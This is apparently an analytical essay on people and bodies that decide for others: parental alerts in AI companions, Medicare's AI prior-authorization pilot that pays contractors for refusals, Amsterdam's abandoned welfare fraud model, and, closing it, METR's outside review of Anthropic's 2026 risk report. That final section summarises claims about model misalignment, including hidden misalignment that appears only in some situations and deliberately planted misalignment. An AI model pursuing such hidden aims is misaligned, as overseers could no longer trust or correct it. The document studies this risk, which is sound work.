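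For *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 26 parents and experts about real conversations between young people and characters on Character.AI, a role-playing service. The experts had a background in developmental psychology, such as a relevant degree. Parents tended to judge a conversation by a single worrying event, such as one mention of suicide or some flirting, while experts looked for patterns over time, such as growing dependence on a character.

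Parents and experts also disagreed about alerts. Many parents wanted them for sex, drugs and bullying as well as crises. Most experts would involve parents only in a crisis and otherwise offer the teenager a hotline or a professional. They warned that teenagers who felt watched would stop confiding, and one thought that no young person would willingly use a service that logged every conversation for their parents.

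This warning is plausible, but it is a prediction by adults. Neither research team interviewed teenagers about alerts, and Driscoll and colleagues list the absence of children's views among their study's limitations. Yu and colleagues cite earlier work in which 76% of children's reviews of parental control apps gave one star. Those ratings show resentment, but they don't show that children stopped asking for help, and children who are content with such an app seldom write reviews. A useful study would compare what teenagers disclose to a chatbot before and after their parents turn on alerts.

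Teenagers may also know things about their own use that parents cannot. *What Parents Can See* (2026) compared parents' and teenagers' discussions of AI companions on Reddit. It found that the two groups gave different accounts, and it attributes the differences to what parents can observe. Parents mostly restricted or supervised, and they hardly ever used a companion with their child. Like relatives who predict a patient's wishes, parents can misjudge someone they know well. A fuller transcript might correct some of those errors, but so might asking the teenager, which would not require reading her messages.

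Parents and experts in Yu and colleagues' study both wanted parents to hear about a serious risk of suicide, so they disagree less than it seems. On lesser matters, the experts have the better case, because honouring a teenager's objection to sharing a question about a crush or a quarrel would do little harm. A standing right to read transcripts would expose all of these conversations to catch a few dangerous ones. OpenAI's brief alert is closer to the right balance, but it should give the time of the conversation and help the parent start talking to the teenager about it. People in both groups asked for this kind of context and guidance.

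### When the parent is the danger

The testers' invented teenagers included Amara, a suicidal 14-year-old who lived with an abusive father. A tester writing as Amara told ChatGPT that her father would kill her if it contacted him. No alert went out. If Amara had been real, that failure might have protected her from her father but left her alone with the crisis.

OpenAI's controls allow only one parent or guardian for each teenager, and its published rules don't provide for alerting anyone else if that parent is the threat. Identity checks can confirm that a man is Amara's father but not that he is safe. Unlinking would not help much, because OpenAI would tell him. In 2025 the company said it was working out when to contact emergency services, for example if a life was in immediate danger and it could not reach a parent. That example would not cover Amara's case, because the father would be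 easy to reach.

Less extreme cases are probably more common. Some experts in Yu and colleagues' study expected certain parents to overreact or lack the skills to help. One warned that a chatbot could put a teenager at risk by openly contradicting the parents about gender or sexuality. An alert triggered by the word "sex" could expose a gay teenager to a hostile parent even when there is no crisis.

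Under the federal research rules, a review board may waive parental permission for abused children only if it puts another protection in place. OpenAI could take the same approach to alerts. If a teenager says that a parent is hurting her, the reviewer could withhold the alert from that parent and bring in a crisis counsellor or a child-protection service instead.

Some teenagers would make false accusations to keep their parents from finding out, and a reviewer who sees only a chat can't reliably identify them. But the reviewer would only have to decide whom to tell first, not whether the accusation was true. A teenager who lied would still get a call from a trained counsellor, who could involve the parents once it seemed safe. Good parents would find out later, and that delay could matter a great deal if the teenager was about to act. In an immediate emergency, the reviewer should therefore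 contact the emergency services rather than wait for the counsellor.

### Letting the user choose who hears

OpenAI lets adults choose for themselves who, if anyone, receives alerts. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (May 2026) announced an optional feature that lets a user name one person, such as a friend or relative, whom the company may notify about a serious risk of suicide. As with the parental alerts, software flags the conversation and trained reviewers assess it. The contact must be an adult and may decline, and ChatGPT tells the user when it may notify that person, according to heise online's *ChatGPT introduces optional trusted contact for mental health crises*.

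Having users name a contact is much closer to consent, because they choose the proxy and can avoid a dangerous relative. Like an advance directive, however, it works only if set up beforehand. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) points out that this may be hard for a person already in crisis. NPR estimates that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT, and the feature does not help those who never name a contact.

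At 17, Leila can have only a parent or guardian receive OpenAI's alerts. The parental link ends when she turns 18, and OpenAI will then alert nobody unless she has named someone. OpenAI could ask her to choose a trusted contact before then.

It could also let older teenagers name a second adult while they still live at home. A free choice would be risky, because a 15-year-old might name an older boyfriend who was exploiting her. A parent's veto would prevent this but wouldn't help Amara. Limiting the choice to people such as a school counsellor or the family doctor would avoid both problems, as long as the person named agreed to take the role and could answer at night.

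## Contractors who review Medicare requests and are paid from the savings

In a Medicare pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), private contractors decide whether to approve patients' treatment, and they earn money only when they refuse. The pilot began on 1 January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and is due to run until the end of 2031.

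WISeR applies to Original Medicare, in which the federal government directly insures people, most of them 65 or older. Private insurers often make doctors get approval before an expensive procedure, a practice called *prior authorization*. Original Medicare required this for only a few services until WISeR added 13 more, including steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and operations to fuse bones in the neck. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, assigned a technology company to each state to review the requests with the help of AI.

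### From request to refusal

Suppose Ruth, who is 78 and lives in Washington, has a collapsed bone in her spine. Her doctor wants to inject cement to stabilise it, which is one of the 13 services. Under the rules in CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) and CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), her case would go like this:

1. Her doctor sends the contractor a request with her medical records.
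2. The contractor's software compares the records with Medicare's existing coverage rules. It can approve the request without any human involvement.
3. If the request seems to fall short, one of the contractor's clinicians must review it before the contractor can refuse. CMS expects an answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger her life or health.
4. After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request any number of times and ask to discuss it with one of the contractor's clinicians.
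5. The doctor can also treat Ruth without approval, after warning her in writing that Medicare will probably not pay. Medicare then refuses the bill, and only at that point can she or the doctor appeal.

Doctors may skip the request, but the contractor reviews the bill after treatment and before Medicare pays. Ruth receives a copy of the decision. She has no formal way to object until she has had the procedure and may owe thousands of dollars for it.

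### What a refusal earns

CMS pays the contractor a share of what Medicare would have spent. For each refusal that stands, the formula is

payment = benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The benchmark is the average amount Medicare has recently paid for treatment involving that procedure in that area. The discount is the share of claims for the procedure that Medicare was refusing as medically unnecessary before the pilot, so that contractors are not paid for savings that would have happened anyway. The quality multiplier is 100%, 95% or 90%, depending on the contractor's scores on measures such as accuracy and speed.

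If the benchmark for Ruth's procedure is $6,000, the discount is 3%, and the contractor has a good quality score, the contractor earns $6,000 × 0.97 × 0.25 = $1,455 for refusing the request and nothing for approving it. The contractor loses the payment if it approves a resubmission within 120 days or if Medicare pays the bill after an appeal.

In *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared this arrangement with the usual one. The contractors that normally process Medicare claims are paid the cost of their reviews, whatever they decide. Medicare does pay some auditors a share of the money they recover, but they examine bills that Medicare has already paid, so their mistakes do not stop anyone from getting treatment. GAO described WISeR as effectively transferring authority over certain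 claims to companies whose pay depends on reducing Medicare's spending.

In the notation of the kitchen example, the contractor's stake S is $1,455 for refusing and zero for approving. This payment rule gives every contractor a conflict of interest regardless of ownership, even though CMS requires contractors to disclose their financial interests and document that their ownership creates no clear conflict of interest.

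The exemption rules add another conflict of interest. CMS planned to begin exempting doctors from prior approval in July 2026 if they had submitted at least ten requests and the contractor had approved at least 90% of them. The contractor earns nothing from an exempt doctor, and its own decisions determine who becomes exempt. If a doctor has submitted ten requests, two refusals are enough to keep that doctor under review.

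### How little an appeal deters

CMS presents the loss of payment after an appeal as a safeguard against wrongful refusals. To see how strong it is, let q be the chance that a wrongful refusal leads to a successful appeal. The contractor's expected payment is then

(1 − q) × the contractor's share × the cost of the procedure

No figures seem to be public on how often patients in the pilot appeal or win. Suppose they appeal 7% of wrongful refusals and win two-thirds of those appeals. Then q is 0.07 × 0.67, or about 4.7%. Ruth's procedure costs $5,820 after the discount, so the contractor can expect $1,387 for wrongly refusing it, which is $68 less than if patients could not appeal.

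The next table keeps the success rate at two-thirds and changes only how many patients appeal.

| Share of wrongful refusals that patients appeal | Chance of a successful appeal (q) | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 4.7% | $1,387 |
| 25% | 16.7% | $1,213 |
| 50% | 33.3% | $970 |
| 100% | 66.7% | $485 |

A wrongful refusal would be profitable even if every patient appealed, because the contractor gives back what it earned but pays no fine. At the 7% rate, CMS would have to charge the contractor about $30,000 for each appeal it lost, five times the price of the procedure, to make wrongful refusals unprofitable.

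Wrongly refused patients may win more than two-thirds of their appeals, but this would make little difference if only 7% appealed. The true appeal rate could be higher or lower, though patients must first risk paying for the procedure, which probably discourages many from appealing.

Resubmission is a stronger check because it is free for the patient and can happen before treatment. If doctors get half of the wrongful refusals reversed this way, the expected payment falls to about $694. The contractor must also pay for each extra review, and CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* argues that this gives it a reason to decide correctly the first time. But the contractor decides whether to approve the resubmission, and it loses $1,455 if it does. The people who hear appeals have no such stake, but a patient can appeal only after having the procedure.

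The quality multiplier also has less effect than it seems to. Suppose a contractor correctly refuses 1,000 requests like Ruth's and earns $1,455,000. It then wrongly refuses 200 more, and auditors lower its quality score. After appeals at the 7% rate, its total earnings would be roughly as follows.

| | 5% quality cut | 10% quality cut |
|---|---|---|
| No wrongful refusals reversed on resubmission | $1,646,000 | $1,559,000 |
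| Half reversed on resubmission | $1,514,000 | $1,434,000 |

The contractor comes out ahead in three of the four cases, before counting the cost of extra reviews. CMS can impose heavier penalties, such as withholding payments or ending the contract. A contractor that expected CMS to use them would have good reason to be careful, so deterrence depends mostly on how willing CMS is to punish companies it needs to run the pilot.

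### The clinician behind each refusal

CMS's other main safeguard is that a clinician must review every refusal. This should catch some of the software's errors, such as a missed scan in Ruth's file. It makes sense to put the extra check on refusals, since wrongly refusing care can leave a patient in pain. Wrongful approvals mostly waste money, though some unnecessary procedures do harm.

The clinician may still defer to the software. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that sued CMS for records of the pilot, cites research showing that AI recommendations often influence the people who review them. The clinician also works for the company that earns $1,455 from the refusal, whereas an advocate for a child who might donate marrow is independent. So the review is better suited to correcting honest mistakes than to countering a conflict of interest.

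Outsiders could learn more if CMS published how often clinicians overrule the software and how long they spend on each case. A high rate of agreement could mean either that the software is accurate or that nobody is reading the files. CMS could find out which by adding test requests that clearly meet the rules but carry a recommendation to refuse, and counting how many the clinicians approve.

Patients cannot see how contractors review their requests. BBC Science Focus' *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states* describes a patient, Magnuson, whose doctors asked three times for a steroid injection for his back. After the third refusal, he came to believe that AI had made the decision. CMS's rules required a clinician to review all three refusals, so either the contractor broke the rules or Magnuson could not see the clinician's part in the decision.

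### What the released records show

*New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) introduces about 1,000 pages of records that EFF's lawsuit produced in September 2026. In the first three months, two of the six contractors together refused more than 20,000 requests. Virtix Health, which handles Washington, refused more requests than it approved. One request went unanswered for 83 days, although the target was three.

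A refusal rate above half is high, but it doesn't prove the refusals were wrong. CMS chose these services because it suspected doctors overused them, and a contractor may also refuse a request because documents are missing. Differences in refusal rates between states don't prove it either, because doctors in one state may send weaker requests than doctors in another.

A second release, of more than 800 pages, followed on 27 October. Cohen and Guariglia (2026) announced it in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*. It included letters that CMS had sent to four of the six contractors between January and March. Hanson reported their contents in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*.

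| Contractor | CMS's complaint | Contractor's written reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon (New Jersey) | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took full responsibility and said it had resolved most of the causes |
| Zyter (Arizona) | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients | Blamed technical problems and a late start, and said clinical review was unaffected |
| Virtix Health (Washington) | Blank or incomplete letters, and "denial patterns that raise questions" | None in the release |
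| Innovaccer (Ohio) | Online portal still not working after a month's extension | None in the release |

CMS threatened to withhold Innovaccer's payments if it missed further deadlines. According to EFF, the agency also required Virtix to submit a plan to correct its problems.

Most of these failures look more like incompetence than greed. A contractor earns nothing from a request it has not answered, so it did not profit directly from the backlogs. Before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that it would automatically approve every request until its software was ready, which meant giving up its income from refusals. It had asked for more time, but CMS had decided not to delay the start.

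The complaint about Virtix's refusals is more worrying, because Virtix earns money when it refuses a request. CMS could investigate by sending the same few hundred anonymised requests to all six contractors and to a panel of doctors with no stake in the result. It could also check whether contractors refuse expensive procedures more often than cheap ones when the panel finds the requests equally strong. That pattern would suggest that money is swaying the reviewers, since the payment rises with the price of the refused procedure and an honest but overly strict reviewer would have no reason to treat expensive procedures differently.

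The records contain many reports of harm but few measurements of it. In feedback about Innovaccer, one medical provider described patients "calling our offices crying in pain" while they waited. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reported that a New Jersey patient had gone to hospital for more expensive care before a back procedure was approved. In April, a Washington State Hospital Association survey of 16 hospitals found that procedures that used to take about two weeks were waiting four to eight weeks for approval alone. These sources may overstate the harm, because hospitals lose income when procedures stop and angry doctors are more likely to fill in a feedback form, but CMS's own letters confirm that several contractors were badly behind.

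### Why fewer procedures may not mean less waste

Medical providers complained of delayed and cancelled procedures in the feedback that EFF obtained, so doctors may be performing fewer procedures than before the pilot. A drop in the number of procedures would suggest that the pilot is changing what care patients receive, but it would not show whether they needed the care they missed.

Suppose doctors in one state used to perform 1,000 of these procedures a month and now perform 800. The missing 200 could all have been useless, or some could have been for patients like Ruth. Some may only be delayed. Some patients may have gone to another state for treatment. An Oklahoma cattle farmer told Tahir he might go to Kansas to avoid the approval process. Doctors may also have stopped requesting approval because the paperwork takes too long, which would reduce necessary and unnecessary procedures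 alike.

Researchers would have to follow the patients to find out. They could compare pain, falls, hospital stays and painkiller use between people whose requests contractors refused and similar people in states without the pilot. CMS plans to monitor outcomes of this kind, including emergency visits and deaths, but these broad measures could easily miss a woman who spends two more months in pain at home without going to hospital.

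### A doctor's stake and a contractor's

The government has a reasonable case for reviewing these procedures. CMS cites estimates that waste makes up about a quarter of US health spending, and that Original Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022. Waste also hurts patients, since an unnecessary operation carries the same risks as a necessary one. One study that CMS cites linked as many as 6,700 premature deaths to treatment by doctors and other providers who were later prosecuted for fraud or abuse.

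Doctors are also proxies with a conflict of interest. Original Medicare pays them for each service, so Ruth's doctor earns more by recommending the procedure than by advising her to wait. The government can fairly say that, before the pilot, the only person judging whether she needed treatment was usually someone who profited from providing it.

CMS also has evidence that prior authorization can reduce spending without obvious harm. When Medicare required it for repeated non-emergency ambulance trips, an evaluation found no increase in emergency care, hospital stays or deaths. CMS reports that half-yearly spending on five outpatient services, including eyelid surgery and treatment of varicose veins, fell from $51 million in late 2019 to $35 million in late 2023.

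Critics answer that the payment rule replaces one conflict of interest with another. The American Medical Association, which represents doctors and so has an interest of its own, warned CMS of a "clear risk" that contractors would refuse necessary care to increase savings. In a May background paper, the Senate Finance Committee (2026) similarly wrote that contractors have a financial incentive to refuse requests because they share in the savings.

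The critics have the better argument on payment, though not on whether Medicare should review these procedures at all. Medicare's earlier prior authorization was handled by its usual contractors, who earn the same whatever they decide. The results for ambulances and outpatient services therefore support reviewing requests, but they are not evidence for paying reviewers for refusals. The two opposing conflicts of interest also don't cancel out as they might in a lawsuit, where each side argues for its own interest and a neutral judge decides, because in WISeR the contractor has a stake in the decision and also makes it.

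A flat fee for each review would remove the contractor's stake in the outcome, but also its reason to look hard for waste, since approving everything takes the least work. CMS would need outside clinicians to check random samples of both approvals and refusals, and would have to penalize the contractor financially for errors of either kind. These checks would also protect patients who never appeal.

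CMS points to Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to Original Medicare, as an example of insurers using AI to reduce waste. One of those insurers, UnitedHealth, faces a lawsuit over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The families who sued allege that the company relied on it to cut off care that doctors considered necessary, knowing that few patients would appeal. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. According to Artificer Health's *The Federal AI Prior Authorization Paradox*, the two sides were still exchanging evidence in spring 2026, and UnitedHealth had until 29 April to produce tens of thousands of documents about the tool. A Medicare Advantage insurer has a conflict of interest similar to a WISeR contractor's, because it generally keeps money it does not spend on care. But the allegations remain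 unproven, and they concern a tool that the WISeR pilot does not use.

### The pilot in Congress

The health department argued that the WISeR pilot changed nobody's rights because Medicare's coverage rules stayed the same. In May, GAO answered that changing who makes the decisions, and how they are paid, could change the decisions. It concluded that the department should have submitted the pilot to Congress before starting it. That conclusion allowed members to force a vote on repeal.

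Democrats introduced repeal resolutions in both chambers that month (Becker's, *Democrats ramp up efforts to repeal Medicare prior authorization pilot*). In June they also pressed CMS for more data on the pilot (Olsen, 2026, *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*). The Senate voted 50 to 46 in July, along party lines, against taking up the resolution. Some Republicans also opposed the pilot. A month before the vote, the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee had approved a spending bill that would have barred federal money for WISeR or anything like it in Original Medicare.

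That bill stalled, and Congress passed a temporary spending law that left the pilot running. The law expires on 11 December 2026, and Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January. If the pilot continues, it could expand to more urgent care. A CMS planning document from June 2025, which EFF obtained, listed cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances among services the agency might add.

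CMS can fix the incentive without waiting for Congress. It already changed the payment method in December 2025 by amending its agreement with the contractors.

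## Welfare recipients who objected to Amsterdam's fraud model

In 2019 Amsterdam's welfare department began designing Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications for investigation. Unlike the Medicare contractors, the department's staff earned no fee for catching people, but the city expected to save €2.4 million a year. The city also wanted to investigate fewer innocent people, and it asked a council of welfare recipients and their advocates for advice. In March 2022 the council told the city to stop. The city continued for another 20 months, then abandoned the model because it could not rule out discrimination.

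Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated the project together. The city gave them its code and ran their tests on real data. The main story is the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

Amsterdam tried hard to be fair because of a national scandal. In 2019 it emerged that the Dutch government had used an algorithm to build risk profiles of parents who claimed childcare benefits. Over six years, officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Many families fell into debt, and the government resigned in 2021. Amnesty International (2023) says the algorithm was discriminatory and contributed to the scandal.

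### How Smart Check chose applications

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass a doubtful application to investigators. The investigators may demand bank records, summon the applicant or, in some cases, visit her home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing.

Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's initial review of applications, but it could not reject anyone. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, one employee would check whether a flagged application deserved investigation, another would investigate, and a third would make the decision.

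The model used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file. The city left out gender and nationality, and avoided stand-ins for them such as postcodes. It chose an *explainable boosting machine*, which calculates each input's contribution separately and adds up the results, so officials can see what raised a score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went for further investigation.

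The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations. If caseworkers had treated one group more harshly, the model could learn to do the same. Suspicious cases were also overrepresented in this data. City staff had labelled more than half of the past cases as worth investigating, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

### Four ways to be fair

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares four measures of fairness, using results from the first version of the model.

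| Measure | What it asks | Dutch nationals | Other nationals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | What share of the group does the model flag? | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate | What share of the flags are wrong? | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive share | What share of the whole group does the model wrongly flag? | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | What share of people with nothing to investigate does the model flag? | 25.9% | 43.9% |

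The model looks biased against foreign nationals on three of these measures and against Dutch nationals on the false discovery rate. The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted needless investigations to burden every group equally.

That was a reasonable choice, but it would not have treated innocent applicants equally. The figures imply that about 60% of the foreign nationals in these data deserved investigation, compared with 47% of the Dutch. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.7% of each group, a foreign national who did not deserve investigation would have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch national. When groups differ in this way, no realistic model can satisfy all four measures. Some of the difference may reflect bias, since the city admitted its labels were partly subjective.

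In May 2022 the team ran the model on recent applications, and investigators checked its flags with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The team also tested the caseworkers and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

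To correct the model, the team *reweighted* its training data so that some past cases counted more than others. Suppose investigators had found problems with 50 of 100 Western applicants and 70 of 100 non-Western ones. Counting each Western problem case as 1.2 cases and each non-Western one as 0.86 gives each group about 60 problem cases. Counting each clean case as 1.33 cases for non-Western applicants and 0.8 for Western ones gives each group about 40 clean cases. The model is then less likely to treat facts common among non-Western applicants as signs of a problem.

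After reweighting, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, and the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. But the gap in false discovery rates grew, and so did the model's existing bias against full-time parents.

### The live pilot

Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 real applications in a 2023 pilot, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research site, dates the pilot from April to August, while Lighthouse Reports dates it from June to August.

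The city had built the model to flag fewer people than caseworkers did, but the model flagged more, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. The bias had also reversed, so that women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were also more likely than foreigners to be wrongly flagged.

Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold of 0.56 was too low for ordinary applicants, which would explain the extra flags but not the reversed bias. Some of the reversal could be due to chance. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the 800 men, a 22% gap would mean it wrongly flagged about 98 of the 800 women. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time.

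The city's summary says the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. The journalists' account is better supported, because they published their data and code, whereas the summary gives no figures. Still, the comparison with caseworkers is rough. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, but the main story describes a person reviewing the same applications.

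The city could not rule out discrimination. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot, though some of the team wanted another year. The city went back to relying on caseworkers, whose bias the project had exposed. It estimated that it had spent €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on the consulting firm Deloitte.

### What the Participation Council said

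The Participation Council advised Amsterdam on welfare policy. The ordinance governing it, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Vaststellen van de Verordening op de Participatieraad* (2015), allowed up to 15 members and reserved at least a third of the seats for individual recipients and the rest for organisations that represented them. People who carried out welfare policy for the city could not join. The city executive had to consider the council's advice, but the ordinance did not require it to follow the advice or answer in writing.

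City staff presented Smart Check to the council in autumn 2021, about two years after design began. They explained its purpose, data and inputs, and the bias analysis so far. After two more meetings, the council advised the city to end the project. It argued that inputs such as year of birth were discriminatory. It considered processing so much personal data disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It also objected that the city was using algorithms on citizens without transparency or democratic control.

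The team removed age and other inputs, took more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly, and continued working on the model. The council stopped taking part. Two months after the council gave its advice, the first tests showed the bias against migrants.

The consultation partly met the pediatricians' rule against asking for a view without meaning to weigh it. The council received real information and changed the model. But Openresearch.amsterdam concludes that citizen participation "played a crucial role", which could easily suggest that recipients supported the result. Recipients improved the model after asking the city to abandon it, so their contribution should not be read as assent.

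Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have supported Smart Check. "There was too much emotion in that group," he said. He joined after the reweighting, so his view is not evidence of what his colleagues expected in 2021. If they expected the council to refuse and meant to continue regardless, they should have told the council that it could influence the inputs but not the decision to go ahead.

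### Objecting to errors, and to being scored at all

The city could address the objection to year of birth by deleting that input, but the privacy objection would apply even to a model that never made a mistake. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city informally, raised both kinds of objection. He warned that reweighting by nationality could leave migrant women worse off, and questioned whether a city may use data about the past to judge what its citizens will do.

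The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised benefit recipients' trust in AI only slightly and did not change their basic rejection of it. This suggests that many recipients object to more than errors, since an appeal can correct a mistake but does not help someone who does not want to be scored at all.

The city had a fair answer to the objection that the model was disproportionate. Caseworkers already examined every application, and until 2007 the city visited every applicant's home. The 3% figure also counts only fraud, while checks can catch honest mistakes that would later leave people owing money. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) reports that the aim was to prevent such debts, not to catch as many fraudsters as possible. The city projected that the model would keep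 up to 125 people out of debt collection. The city needed to make this case to the council, because deleting a few inputs did not answer the objection.

### What their refusal should have done

Welfare recipients are competent adults, but they cannot each have a veto, because anyone committing fraud would use it too. Their collective refusal could still have required the city to give reasons, triggered an outside review or stopped the project.

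A duty to give written reasons would have placed little burden on the city. It would have had to explain why the likely benefits justified scoring everyone, and it could have sent that explanation to the elected city council. Council members learned about Smart Check only in March 2023, a year after the recipients objected. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, felt the city was informing them, not asking them to decide. The officials believed in the project, so written reasons probably would not have changed their minds, but politicians could have debated it much earlier.

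The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and Deloitte all approved Smart Check. In November 2023, De Zwart recommended ending it because the city had not shown that it was useful enough to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. More reviewers would have helped only if they had considered whether the city should score applicants at all. The Participation Council should therefore have helped choose the reviewers and set their questions.

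If the city had stopped the model in March 2022, it would have saved some of the money and spared some people a needless investigation. But it would probably not have run the tests that revealed the caseworkers' bias. Applicants still face that bias, because caseworkers make the same kind of judgment without a model.

The best response would have been to pause any use on live applications. The elected council could then have considered the recipients' objections, the city's written reasons and an independent review before voting on the pilot. The federal rules on child research similarly send studies that fit no ordinary category to outside experts and public comment. A pause would not have satisfied members who opposed any use of their data, because the team could have kept testing on past applications. The pilot might still have gone ahead, but elected politicians would have had to defend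 it.

### Can 15 people speak for 35,000?

Officials could reasonably object that a council of 15 cannot speak for about 35,000 recipients. People who volunteer for it may be more distrustful than most recipients, and someone a caseworker had wrongly investigated might have welcomed the model. De Koning's remark about emotion seems to be the closest city officials have come to making this argument publicly.

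However, the city created the council to represent recipients, aimed for a membership that reflected them and appointed the members itself. It can hardly present their involvement as citizen participation and then call them unrepresentative when they object. The city could also have surveyed a random sample of 400 recipients, which would have measured support to within about five percentage points. It could have asked them separately about the model's inputs and about being scored at all.

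Amsterdam abolished the Participation Council in January 2024. The decision, Gemeente Amsterdam (2024), cites an evaluation that found the arrangement was not working properly, and does not mention Smart Check. A year later, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) created a successor with six to twelve members and more staff support. The city executive chooses the first members and the chair. Former Participation Council members cannot join. The stated reason is to let new people take part.

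An amendment that October (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025) also opened seats to people the executive considers to have relevant experience, expertise or ties to recipients. The city aims to keep at least six seats for recipients and their representatives. The extra support may help members with technical subjects, but the body they advise now has more control over who the members are. The city must still consider their advice but does not have to answer it in writing.

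Amsterdam's executive has promised more control over algorithms, mostly for itself. In *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023), it rejected a ban as undesirable and unnecessary, and said that high-risk algorithms would need its approval. This requirement should stop officials from launching such a model on their own authority, but it gives welfare recipients no new say.

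### What European law offers

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, treats AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits as high-risk. Smart Check would almost certainly have qualified, because it profiled applicants. The Act gives people affected by such systems several protections:

- competent staff must oversee the system and be able to override it;
- a public body must assess the risks to people's fundamental rights before first using it;
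- the body must tell people that it is using the system on them;
- people can ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them.

In July 2026, The National Law Review reported that an amendment that month had postponed the main duties to 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products.

These protections would have changed little for the Participation Council. Smart Check already had human checks, a human rights assessment and scores that officials could explain. The Act does not require a city to consult the people it scores or to stop if they object.

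The General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, comes closer to a right to refuse. Article 22 prohibits decisions based solely on profiling if they significantly affect someone, unless a specific law allows them. Çapkurt (2025) explains in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering* how the EU's Court of Justice applied this rule in 2023 to Schufa, a German credit bureau. The court held that Schufa's score was itself such a decision, because banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

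The Dutch state's lawyers then advised that using profiles to select people for extra tax checks was probably a decision of this kind. The Dutch data protection authority disagreed in October 2024 and set five conditions under which agencies may profile without a specific law. Agencies must address the risk of discrimination beforehand and keep checking for it, and nothing may happen to anyone until a person has meaningfully reviewed the case. The profiling must have no other significant automatic effects, and people must be able to know about it. Çapkurt, who is also vice-chair of Amsterdam's Personal Data Commission, considers this advice questionable.

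Whether Smart Check broke Article 22 would depend largely on how often the employee who checked each flag rejected it. If the employee sent 95 of every 100 flagged applications to an investigator, the score in effect determined the outcome, as it did at the banks. If the employee rejected half of them, the human check was probably meaningful. The city could help settle the question by publishing the rejection rate from the pilot.

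## Outside reviewers who judge AI risk on the public's behalf

Amsterdam had about 35,000 welfare recipients, and their council could at least meet the officials building the model. An advanced AI system that went badly wrong could harm anyone, including people who have never used one. The developer is the public's first proxy, because it decides whether its own model is safe enough to use and sell. Some developers then invite outsiders to check that judgment. In 2026 METR, a Californian nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI, published several such checks on Anthropic.

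### Anthropic's case that the risk was low

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks of the models it had on 15 July. The most capable was "Model 2", which only its own staff could use. One long section covers *misalignment*, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from this as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, according to a blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has eight claims, which in plain terms are:

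1. the models probably cannot do much serious harm without anyone noticing;
2. the misalignment Anthropic knows about is unlikely to do much harm;
3. severe misalignment that affects everything a model does, and that Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely;
4. hidden misalignment that appears only in certain situations is unlikely to do much harm;
5. safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from misalignment that is known or appears only in certain situations;
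6. safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent one from misalignment that is hidden and affects everything;
7. Anthropic has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong;
8. the risk that someone has deliberately made a model misaligned is low.

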